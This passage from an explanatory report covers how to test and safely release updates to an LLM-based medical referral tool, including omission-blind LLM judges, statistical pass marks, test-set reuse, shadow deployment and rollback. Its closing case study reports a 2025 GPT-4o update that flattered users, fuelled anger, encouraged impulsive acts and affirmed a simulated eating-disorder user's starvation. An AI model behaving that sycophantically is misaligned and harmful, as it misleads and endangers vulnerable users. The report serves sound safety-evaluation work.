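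A prompt can also have opposite effects in different products. An instruction that encouraged complete answers improved the general models in NOHARM but made the specialised medical tools worse, probably because those tools already had carefully written instructions. The vendor therefore can't assume that a new prompt tested on the bare model will have the same effect in its product.

Xu and colleagues recommend testing the parts separately as well, because good final answers do not show that each part works. For example, if the referral tool's search stops returning the guideline on giant cell arteritis, the model may still give the right advice from its training. The fault would then stay hidden until the guideline changed. A test of retrieval alone would check whether the search returns the right passage for each case.

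Correct advice from an AI may not reach the patient. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Those with access to AI wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. An update that moves urgent actions from the top of the page to the bottom could cause more of these omissions even if the wording stays the same, and only a test with real users would measure the effect.

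### What public benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks can supply some of the cases, but none covers everything the suite should test. NOHARM covers omissions and severity well, but it contains only text and doesn't test long conversations or misuse.

MedHELM ranks models on many kinds of clinical task, partly with a panel of LLM judges. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement of 0.47 between such a panel and clinicians, which is moderate but higher than the agreement among clinicians themselves. The benchmark's breadth is useful for choosing a model, but after an update the vendor needs to know which referral cases changed, and a ranking doesn't show this.

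HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes conversations with several messages and grades the model's last reply against criteria that physicians wrote. It adds points for good content and subtracts them for bad, so a vendor would have to look at the individual criteria to see whether omissions had replaced harmful statements.

Feier and colleagues cover areas that the others treat lightly, such as privacy, fairness and ethics. They used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to test 11 models on 690 scenarios, and reported each model's worst score as well as its average. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. The average alone would have hidden the complete failure, and Xu and colleagues likewise argue that a good total should never offset a serious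 failure.

The study has limits as a template for the vendor's suite. It combines seven aspects of each answer into one score, so omissions aren't scored separately. GPT-5 graded the answers first and was also one of the models tested, although people reviewed a tenth of the answers, including all the high-risk ones. All the authors work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells healthcare AI.

MedSafe-Dx measures missed and needless escalation but not treatment advice. Its coverage of dangerous conditions also has gaps. Cortico Health Technologies considered a rule that would treat a new temple headache after age 50 as possible giant cell arteritis, but did not adopt it because too little data supported it. A vendor that relied on this benchmark could therefore miss a fault in the case used as the example here.

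A vendor can test its own product on some public benchmarks rather than rely on results for the model it rents. It can submit the product's API to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which includes NOHARM and runs the tests automatically. These tests cover the product's prompt and retrieval source, but not the screen.

### Checklists, clinicians and severity scales

A grader needs a list of specific items to look for. For the woman with suspected giant cell arteritis, the checklist might be: start high-dose steroids today, arrange an urgent specialist assessment, take blood tests without delaying treatment, and tell her to seek emergency care if her sight changes. The grader marks each item as present, partly present or missing.

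Two clinicians should grade each answer separately, with a senior colleague to settle disagreements, as Asgari and colleagues did for clinical notes. They should not know which version produced each answer, because someone who expects the new version to be better may grade its answers more generously.

A safety test suite needs written definitions of its severity grades. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same medical details without written definitions, and their agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With definitions, two models reached 0.66, but this comparison used different models and more details, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement. A clinician from outside the study then applied the same definitions to 12 findings and gave the same grade for nine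 and a grade one step away for the other three.

Human grading is slow. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which physicians took about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary and an LLM judge took 22 seconds. At those speeds, two clinicians who each graded 1,000 answers would spend about 333 hours in total, while an LLM judge would take about six. Few vendors could afford to pay clinicians for that much grading after every update.

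How well a judge performs depends heavily on the task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four fixed categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of questions about eye conditions, a judge's agreement with two doctors was 0.75 to 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 to 0.47 for completeness. The two doctors also agreed with each other less on completeness (0.57) than on accuracy (0.66), so the judge's lower agreement on completeness is partly because completeness is harder to define.

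Pakull and colleagues tested six open models as judges of German clinical texts and got less encouraging results. Replacing the expert panel with a model judge changed 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the choices between two texts, and caused 10.2% of clinical errors to be missed. Individual judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues examined the failure that matters most for this suite. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact from the consultation, such as a drug allergy, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. They then tested eight designs for an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note.

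The first measure was how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the complete note. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The eight designs did it 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered statements, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

In practice, a judge must assess a note without a complete copy to compare it with. Two judge designs checked for missing information and gave a yes-or-no verdict. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. A vendor could not use such a judge because it would wrongly flag too many complete notes.

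The judge probably detects added statements better than omissions because it can compare an added statement with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. Fox and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, including asking eight times, scoring out of ten and having software rewrite the instructions, but none produced a usable detector. The instructions for a judge they use in their own work included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it did not help. When they added an instruction to report omissions, the share of flawed notes the judge flagged rose to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

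#### A partial remedy

Breaking the search for omissions into separate checks did help. The system first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note. The table compares two ways of doing this with the best ordinary judge that gave scores.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
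| Separate steps to list and check the facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that tells the model to do both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note, but the step-by-step method identifies the missing fact and its severity, so a clinician can check the result more easily. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had produced which result, the physician agreed with the step-by-step method on all ten.

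Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion referred to.

The results depend partly on the judge. The ordinary judges all used one GPT model with its reasoning switched off, to reflect common limits on cost and time. One of the designs, when run on a Gemini model with some reasoning switched on, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and less than 4% of the complete ones. It is unclear whether the different model or the reasoning helped. This judge was still much better at finding added or altered statements than omissions.

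People also miss omissions, though perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions and of factual errors.

#### What this means for the referral-advice tool

A system can list the facts for a clinical note from its transcript, but the right actions in referral advice depend on medical judgement, so specialists have to list them in advance, as they did for NOHARM. NOHARM's automated grader picks out the actions in an answer, matches them to the list, and has a second model review the matches. On 1,410 items, the grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). This fits Fox and colleagues' finding that a judge can do well if it has a definite list to check.

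IatroBench shows how much the list matters through its two judges. Claude, using a checklist, scored 551 answers as having at least some harm from omission. Gemini, using a more lenient rubric, scored 477 of those answers zero.

Even with a checklist, a judge can give an overall verdict that contradicts its individual marks. Claude labelled 329 answers as having covered every critical action, but in 98 of them it had marked at least one action as missing. The vendor's software should therefore calculate the result from the individual marks and ignore the judge's overall verdict.

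### How to use a judge safely

The vendor should grade both versions with the same judge, because scores from different judges are not comparable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which different LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. Gringras also found that, on the same scale, Google's models reported the least harm from omission and Anthropic's the most. If the old judge is no longer available, the vendor should regrade the reference version's saved answers with the new judge.

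Grading each answer against a checklist is also better than asking a judge to choose between two answers. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. If the new version's answer always came second, this order bias alone could decide the result.

Clinicians can then focus on the answers where a grading mistake would matter most. Feier and colleagues had people review all high-risk items, all disagreements and a random sample of routine answers. Most corrections concerned dangerous situations such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts, where the judge had scored sympathetic answers too highly when they left out a safety step. The referral-advice vendor should add every negative flip on a severe item to this review. The random sample should come mainly from answers that passed, because any omissions the judge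 missed would be among them.

### When the answer key is wrong

A test can also mislead because its answer key is wrong. MedSafe-Dx's labels for whether a patient needed escalation were originally based on a single severity rating for each disease. Clinicians who reviewed the results noticed that many supposed failures looked reasonable. Cortico Health Technologies then checked 150 cases against a new reference based on medical literature. The reference provided a decision for 142 cases, and the original labels disagreed with it on 37 of those (26%).

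In 25 of the 37 cases, the cause was that the benchmark gave each disease a single rating. For example, it labelled anaemia as benign even when the patient had black stools and took a blood thinner, a combination that suggests dangerous internal bleeding. Other causes included computer-generated diagnoses that the symptoms did not support, and errors in converting the data to text, such as jaundice becoming a "yellow skin lesion".

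The wrong labels changed the results for individual models. The old benchmark counted nine missed serious cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only one of those answers was unsafe under the new reference. Llama 4 Maverick fell from second on an earlier leaderboard to 19th of 20 on the new version, where it missed 17% of serious cases. The new version also changed the scoring rules and added newer models, so the labels were not the only reason for the fall.

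The new reference has its own problems. It was written by two AI models, which rank second and fourth on the leaderboard. The company's authors settled the disagreements with help from the top-ranked model. Clinicians are still checking the result. The audit shows that the old labels were unreliable, but the 26% figure could change.

Clinicians' work is also an imperfect standard for testing. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. They found at least one important discrepancy in every note, and an average of 7 to 11 per note. A test that used these notes as the standard would penalise an AI system for including a fact the clinician had left out.

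Wrong labels are especially misleading after an update, because they can make an improvement look like a new error. Suppose the answer key for the referral-advice tool labels the patient with anaemia and black stools as routine. The old version gives the same answer and is marked correct. The new version correctly recommends urgent referral, so the flip table records a negative flip.

The vendor should therefore have clinicians check the label of every case that flips, without telling them which version gave which answer. Positive flips have to be checked as carefully as negative ones, because if the vendor looked for wrong labels only where the new version had lost points, every correction would favour the new version. Some cases that did not flip will also have wrong labels, because both versions made the same mistake, so the clinicians should check a sample of those too. After correcting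 a label, the vendor has to score both versions again.

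## How many test cases are needed, and when may the update go live?

Once both versions have answered the same cases and clinicians have checked the labels, the vendor has to decide whether a rise in omissions is real and whether it is small enough to accept. Both decisions depend on how many cases the suite contains and how many of them changed results between versions.

### Is the rise in omissions real?

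Update A to the referral-advice tool raised the number of omitted urgent actions from 20 to 40 in 1,000 cases. New omissions appeared in 30 cases, and earlier omissions disappeared in 10. Five cases in each group do not count as flips in the flip table because the tool was wrong both before and after the update. In the first group, these five changed from a needless referral to an omission, and in the second, from an omission to a needless referral.

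McNemar's test shows how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. It ignores the 960 cases in which nothing changed. If the update had no real tendency to add or remove omissions, each of the other 40 cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would expect about 20 new omissions, with a standard deviation of √40 / 2, or 3.2. The actual number, 30, is 10 higher, which is about 3.2 standard deviations. Squaring that ratio gives the usual formula:

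(appeared − disappeared)² / (appeared + disappeared) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

If the update made no real difference, a result of 10 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time (a p-value of about 0.002). The vendor can be fairly confident that the rise is real.

With 100 cases and the same rates, an omission would appear in three cases and disappear in one. Four coin tosses split 3–1 or 4–0, in either direction, 10 times out of 16, so p is about 0.63. The number of omissions would still double, but the test is too small to distinguish that change from chance.

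The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few cases change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, follows a common rule by calculating the coin-toss probability exactly when fewer than 25 cases changed and otherwise using the formula with a small correction. In the 1,000-case example, the correction lowers the result from 10 to 9 and raises p to about 0.003.

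McNemar's test requires both versions to answer the same cases. If the vendor had tested the two versions on different patients, it would have needed about 46% more cases per version for the same precision, because differences between the patients would have added noise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found a larger reduction, with pairing typically cutting the required number of cases by more than half.

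### How large could the rise be?

A p-value does not show how much harm an update might do. For that, the vendor needs a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true change. The observed rise is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(appeared + disappeared − (appeared − disappeared)² / cases) / cases = √(40 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.63 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

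Before the test, the vendor must set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it will accept. The update passes only if the whole of this interval lies below the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point, or 10 more omitted urgent actions per 1,000 patients. The update then fails, because the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The true rise could still be below 1 point, but the vendor has to show that it is.

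This matters most when a test is small. In the 100-case example, the interval runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points. A vendor that looked only at the p-value could truthfully report "no significant increase in omissions" even though the data were compatible with 6 more omissions per 100 patients.

Even a harmless update can fail if the suite is too small. If omissions appeared in 20 of the 1,000 cases and disappeared in another 20, the interval would extend 1.2 points either side of zero, so the update would miss the 1-point margin. The vendor can estimate beforehand how many cases it needs:

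cases = 7.84 × (share of cases that change) / margin²

With the factor of 7.84, an update that has no real effect has an 80% chance of passing. The table shows the result for two shares of changed cases.

| Margin | If 2% of cases change | If 4% of cases change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 390 | 780 |
| 1 point | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.5 points | 6,270 | 12,540 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of test cases needed. The margin should depend on how much harm patients could suffer, but a vendor may be tempted to choose a wide one because its test suite is small.

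The vendor should also set its margin specifically for cases that call for an urgent action, because routine cases dilute the rise in omissions. Adding 1,000 routine cases with no urgent action to omit would reduce the rise from 2 points to 1 without improving the advice. If only 200 of the original cases called for an urgent action, the omission rate among those patients rose from 10% to 20%.

### Errors too rare to appear

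Some errors are so dangerous that the vendor hopes to see none in testing, but seeing none does not mean the error rate is zero. If an error occurs in a share r of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So when 300 cases produce no errors, the upper limit on the true rate is still about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. For n cases without errors, this limit is about 3 / n.

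Tortus AI's revised prompt for filling in electronic records produced no major omissions in 25 notes. By the same calculation, up to about 11% of notes could still contain one.

To show that an error affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, the vendor would need about 3,000 cases without an error. If two clinicians each graded every answer, at ten minutes an answer, they would spend 1,000 hours in total. Concentrating on patients for whom the error is possible is more practical. The vendor would learn much more about omitted steroids from 300 varied cases in which a patient needs steroids at once than from 3,000 ordinary referrals, in which that need might arise only a few times. The cases need to differ because thirty rewordings of each of ten cases would mostly show how the tool handles those ten patients.

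### False alarms when there are many measures

If the vendor uses a 5% threshold, an update that changes nothing will trigger a false alarm on each measure about one time in twenty. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real measures overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but a suite that reports omissions, harmful statements and refusals for several patient groups will regularly produce false alarms. A vendor that wants good news can exploit this by searching 20 measures for one that improved.

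The vendor should therefore name a few primary measures in writing before the test and base its decision on those. It should investigate an alarm on any other measure, ideally with new cases of the same kind. For example, if omissions seem to have risen among patients over 75, but omissions in that age group were not a primary measure, another 200 cases from the group would help show whether the rise was due to chance.

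Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 measures, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. The rise from 20 to 40 omissions, with an exact p-value of 0.22%, would barely count as significant. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect, so it is a poor choice when a false alarm leads to some extra testing and missed harm could blind a patient.

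If an update must pass a non-inferiority test on every primary measure, adding measures blocks more harmless updates without making approval of a harmful one more likely. A harmless update with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 33% chance of passing all five.

### When the same case gets different answers

All these calculations assume one result per case, but a language model can recommend steroids on one run and omit them on the next. Cacioli therefore borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. The tester asks both versions each question several times, then divides the change in the share of right answers by the standard error of that change. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

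The index is better than comparing single answers, but Cacioli's version is too lenient for some questions. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, each version answered each question ten times, and a difference of two right answers was enough to count a question as changed. But if both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores will differ by at least two about half the time. The paper also gives two different totals for the changed questions in that update, 426 and 591.

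Cacioli's check against chance is more informative. When Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels, 95% of trials produced at most 229 apparent declines. The Llama update produced 270. For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the corresponding limit was 299, and there were 254 declines. The Llama declines therefore probably include real ones, but the Qwen declines might all be noise.

The choice of cases can also distort the comparison. Among questions that Llama 3 got right at most two times in ten, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least eight times in ten, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of this is unavoidable, since a score of zero can only rise and a perfect one can only fall. The past failures in the referral tool's suite will therefore tend to make any update look good, because the vendor chose them for the old version's mistakes. The vendor should report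 the results on those cases separately.

#### Right once or right every time

Average accuracy across repeated runs still doesn't show how often a user will meet an error. To measure consistency directly, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and asked 18 models each question six times. One of their measures is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83% on ordinary accuracy but 33% on this measure, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer.

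The strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. The table shows how much this measure separates models that score similarly on a single try.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
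| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On average, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family, so a vendor that tests one wording of each dangerous case could easily miss a failure on another wording.

A model's settings can also affect its consistency. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strictest measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, although it could still answer at least one question in nearly every family. A vendor that made the same change to save money might miss the drop in consistency if it allowed the tool several attempts at each test case.

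Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, but the same arithmetic applies to medical advice. If the referral tool omits steroids in 5% of runs on a particular case, the chance of missing the problem is 95% with one run and 60% with ten. The vendor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

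A vendor cannot run every case 59 times and have clinicians grade the results, but it can run most cases a few times and the most dangerous ones far more often. It can count a dangerous case as failed if even one run omits the essential action. Both versions must have the same number of runs per case, because extra runs would give one version more chances to fail. McNemar's test still works, because each case has one result per version. But ten runs of 100 cases are not equivalent to 1,000 cases, because they cover only 100 patients.

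### Small losses that add up

A vendor may update its tool many times a year. If each new version is allowed to be up to 0.5 points worse than the one before, ten updates can all pass and together lose 5 points. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for a diagnostic classifier with a margin of 5 points on sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. In another, the proposals improved in some periods and declined in others. The table shows final sensitivity under four policies.

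| What each new version must match | Steadily worsening proposals | Improving and worsening proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the developer never updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal only with the version in use allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing it only with the original prevented bio-creep, but a new version could lose later improvements and still be approved because it matched the weak original. Only comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations. This policy also limits the total risk of error across recent tests, rather than allowing a 5% risk in each one.

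The strict policy's main drawback is that good updates have to wait for more evidence. When the developer retrained the classifier on a growing dataset, sensitivity ended at 95.2% under the strict policy, close to the 95.8% under automatic approval. Averaged over the whole period, however, it was 82.5% under the strict policy and 92.2% under automatic approval, so patients would have received worse predictions during the delay.

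The strict policy also relies on this month's better version still being better next month. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose ranking kept changing, the strict policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, below the 71.2% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that such error guarantees hold only while new data resemble the old. A new guideline or a different group of patients could make the referral tool's new data differ from the old.

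*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for AI systems that do statistical analysis. The guarantee limits the probability of ever deploying a version with too many false positives, no matter how many updates developers propose. But it covers only the scenarios in the test, so a deployed version could still fail in ways the test doesn't include.

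A simpler rule for the referral-advice vendor is to compare each update with both the version in use and the reference version, and to replace the reference only when a new version has proved better. An update may then never be more than one margin worse than the best version so far.

### Wearing out the test set

Repeated testing also makes the suite's scores less reliable. Suppose the vendor writes 50 versions of a prompt, all of which would be 90% accurate on new patients, and tests them on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would score about 92% on average by luck, and the vendor would choose it and report a 2-point improvement that did not exist. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows as the vendor reads the failures, adjusts the prompt and tests again.

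*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) showed in simulations that this can happen even when the developer sees only an overall score. The temptation to reuse cases is strong in medicine because good ones are scarce. *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning* (Borfitz, 2019) reports that Gossmann, then at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a conference that each evaluation should be independent of all data the algorithm has previously been given.

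In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who deliberately exploited the test. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, using each result to choose the next change. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. An ordinary test with a 10% error rate approved at least one bad change in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025.

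#### Ways to make the cases last

The safest remedy is to test each update on new cases, but this takes many cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for how many are needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every measured score is close to the true one. For ten updates, it gives about 12,000 cases in total if scores may be off by up to 5 points, and about 300,000 if they may be off by only 1 point. Few clinics could supply even 12,000, though these are worst-case figures and comparing two versions on the same cases takes fewer.

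Gossmann and colleagues tested a cheaper method called Thresholdout, which adds random noise to the score the developer sees, making the peculiarities of the test cases harder to learn. *ThresholdoutAUC*, software from the FDA research division DIDSR, applies the method to AUC, and its simulations cover 30 rounds of model changes on one fixed test set. The method substantially reduced misleading results in these experiments but made the scores slightly less certain.

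Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead had the test return only "approved" or "not approved", and lowered the chance of error allowed in each test to account for repeated attempts. This kept the risk of approving any bad change at 10%. But when the developer mostly proposed good changes, a standard Bonferroni correction approved an average of only two out of up to 15. Methods that reuse part of the error allowance after each approval did better, with averages of 4.5 to 5.5. The most successful one required the developer to specify in advance how it planned to update the model.

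There is evidence that reuse does less damage in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions in which people repeatedly tested models on the same public data. The separate tests that decided the final rankings showed little sign of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes similar results for two popular image collections, including ImageNet, where models that did better on the old test images also did better on new ones. However, the main ImageNet test has 50,000 images, while a medical suite may have a few hundred cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises particular caution when the dataset is small and the stakes are high, as they are here.

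The referral-advice vendor can't hide all its results from its staff, because they have to read failures to fix them. But it can reserve the suite's hidden cases for versions it intends to release. If staff read a failure on a hidden case, that case is no longer hidden, and the vendor should replace it with a new one.

The reference version must also answer any replacement cases, which it cannot do once the AI company has retired the underlying model. The vendor should therefore collect spare hidden cases and save the reference version's answers to them before the retirement date.

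### Pass marks and who can override them

Before testing a release, the vendor should write down the primary measures, margins, number of runs and reference version. Otherwise it will be tempted to relax a margin if the update narrowly fails. The table applies one possible set of pass marks to update A.

| Measure | Pass mark | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls by less than 2.5 points | 2.0-point fall to 2.0-point rise | Pass |
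| Needless referrals | Rise by less than 2 points | 0.3- to 3.7-point fall | Pass |
| Omitted urgent actions | Rise by less than 1 point | 0.8- to 3.2-point rise | Fail |

The update should not go live, even though accuracy is unchanged and there are fewer needless referrals. The vendor also needs a rule for exceptions, because an old version can become unsafe or unavailable. For example, a named clinician could approve an update that failed its tests if the alternative is worse, but would have to record the reason and any extra safeguards.

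Passing the tests permits only the start of a cautious release, because real cases may differ from those in the suite and GPs may use the tool in ways the vendor did not expect.

### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the new version receives real cases and the vendor records its answers, but users see only the old version's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses because it tests accuracy and safety without exposing patients to the new output.

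Shadow deployment can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to the kind of AI agents that control robots. In each round, shadow deployment caught 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 departures from policy that tests in an isolated environment had missed. The unstable retries appeared only under live timing. A referral tool doesn't control a robot, but real traffic could similarly expose slow searches, unusual record formats or answers that exceed a length limit.

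Shadow deployment is much less useful for measuring rare omissions. A group of clinics with 200 patients a month would need nearly 16 months to collect the 3,140 cases that a 1-point margin can require. Live cases also lack an agreed right answer. The vendor can save time by having clinicians review every case where the two versions differ on an urgent action, plus a random sample of the rest to look for cases where both are wrong.

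It also can't show how the new advice would affect doctors or patients, because nobody acts on that advice. A randomised trial could, but running a full one for every update would be impractical. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from an earlier trial, partly because patients who get the same prediction from both versions should get the same care. This works only if the patients, the available treatments and the way doctors respond to the AI have stayed similar. The method is better suited to a model that predicts high or low risk than to a tool that writes advice, since two versions of the tool will rarely produce the same text.

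### Staged rollout and monitoring

The vendor can next release the update to a small share of users, which software companies call a canary release. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes Meta's system for ordinary software updates, which releases each change in phases. After each phase, the system monitors the affected computers for a set period, and if a check fails, it pauses the release or restores the previous version.

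*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests testing prompt changes by sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours while monitoring speed, error rates and user feedback. That can work for a service with millions of users, but in clinics with 200 patients a month, 10% of the traffic over two days is about one patient. These measures can also miss clinical errors, because an answer that omits steroids can arrive quickly, cause no software error and please the GP.

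*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on staged releases mostly concerns software that companies judge by user engagement or system performance. Researchers have done little formal work on releasing new models while the incoming data are also changing. If the referral vendor compares the new version's results this month with the old version's results last month, a flu outbreak could look like an effect of the update. The vendor would do better to run both versions during the same weeks and assign clinics to them at random.

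The vendor should therefore set the length of each stage by the number of relevant patients rather than by elapsed time. During each stage it can track the share of cases with urgent advice, the number of blank or shortened answers, and how often GPs override the tool. If 10% of patients normally get urgent advice, the number in a group of 1,000 would usually vary between 81 and 119 by chance alone, so a fall to 70 would justify an immediate review. These figures don't directly measure omissions, so clinicians still have to grade a random sample of answers.

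### Rollback

Rollback means restoring the previous version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues that developers of AI products should record and restore the whole configuration, not just the model, because a model may depend on a particular search index or way of preparing data. If the referral vendor restored the old model but kept the new prompt, it would create a combination that nobody had tested.

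The vendor should practise a rollback before it needs one. In simulations reported in *Governed Capability Evolution*, only about 78% of rollbacks succeeded when sensor readings were noisy. The vendor must also keep the old version available during the rollout, so the rollout must finish well before the AI company retires that version.

Rolling back the update does not correct advice that GPs have already followed. The vendor needs a record of which version was used for each patient, so that it can find the affected cases, run them through the restored version and warn the GPs whose patients may have missed an urgent action.

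### How OpenAI released and withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, although it had passed most of the company's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them in a test.

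The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

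The table shows what OpenAI's checks had found before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on AI, but release testing did not yet include that work. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and positive user feedback. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

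A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, and the problem was that they liked answers that could harm them. A slower rollout might have limited the damage, since the problem became clear only on Sunday, two days after the update reached everyone.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could do this because it had an earlier version ready, but by then people had been using the new one for up to four days.

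Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It said it would give more weight to expert testers, whose concerns could stop a release even when the A/B results looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

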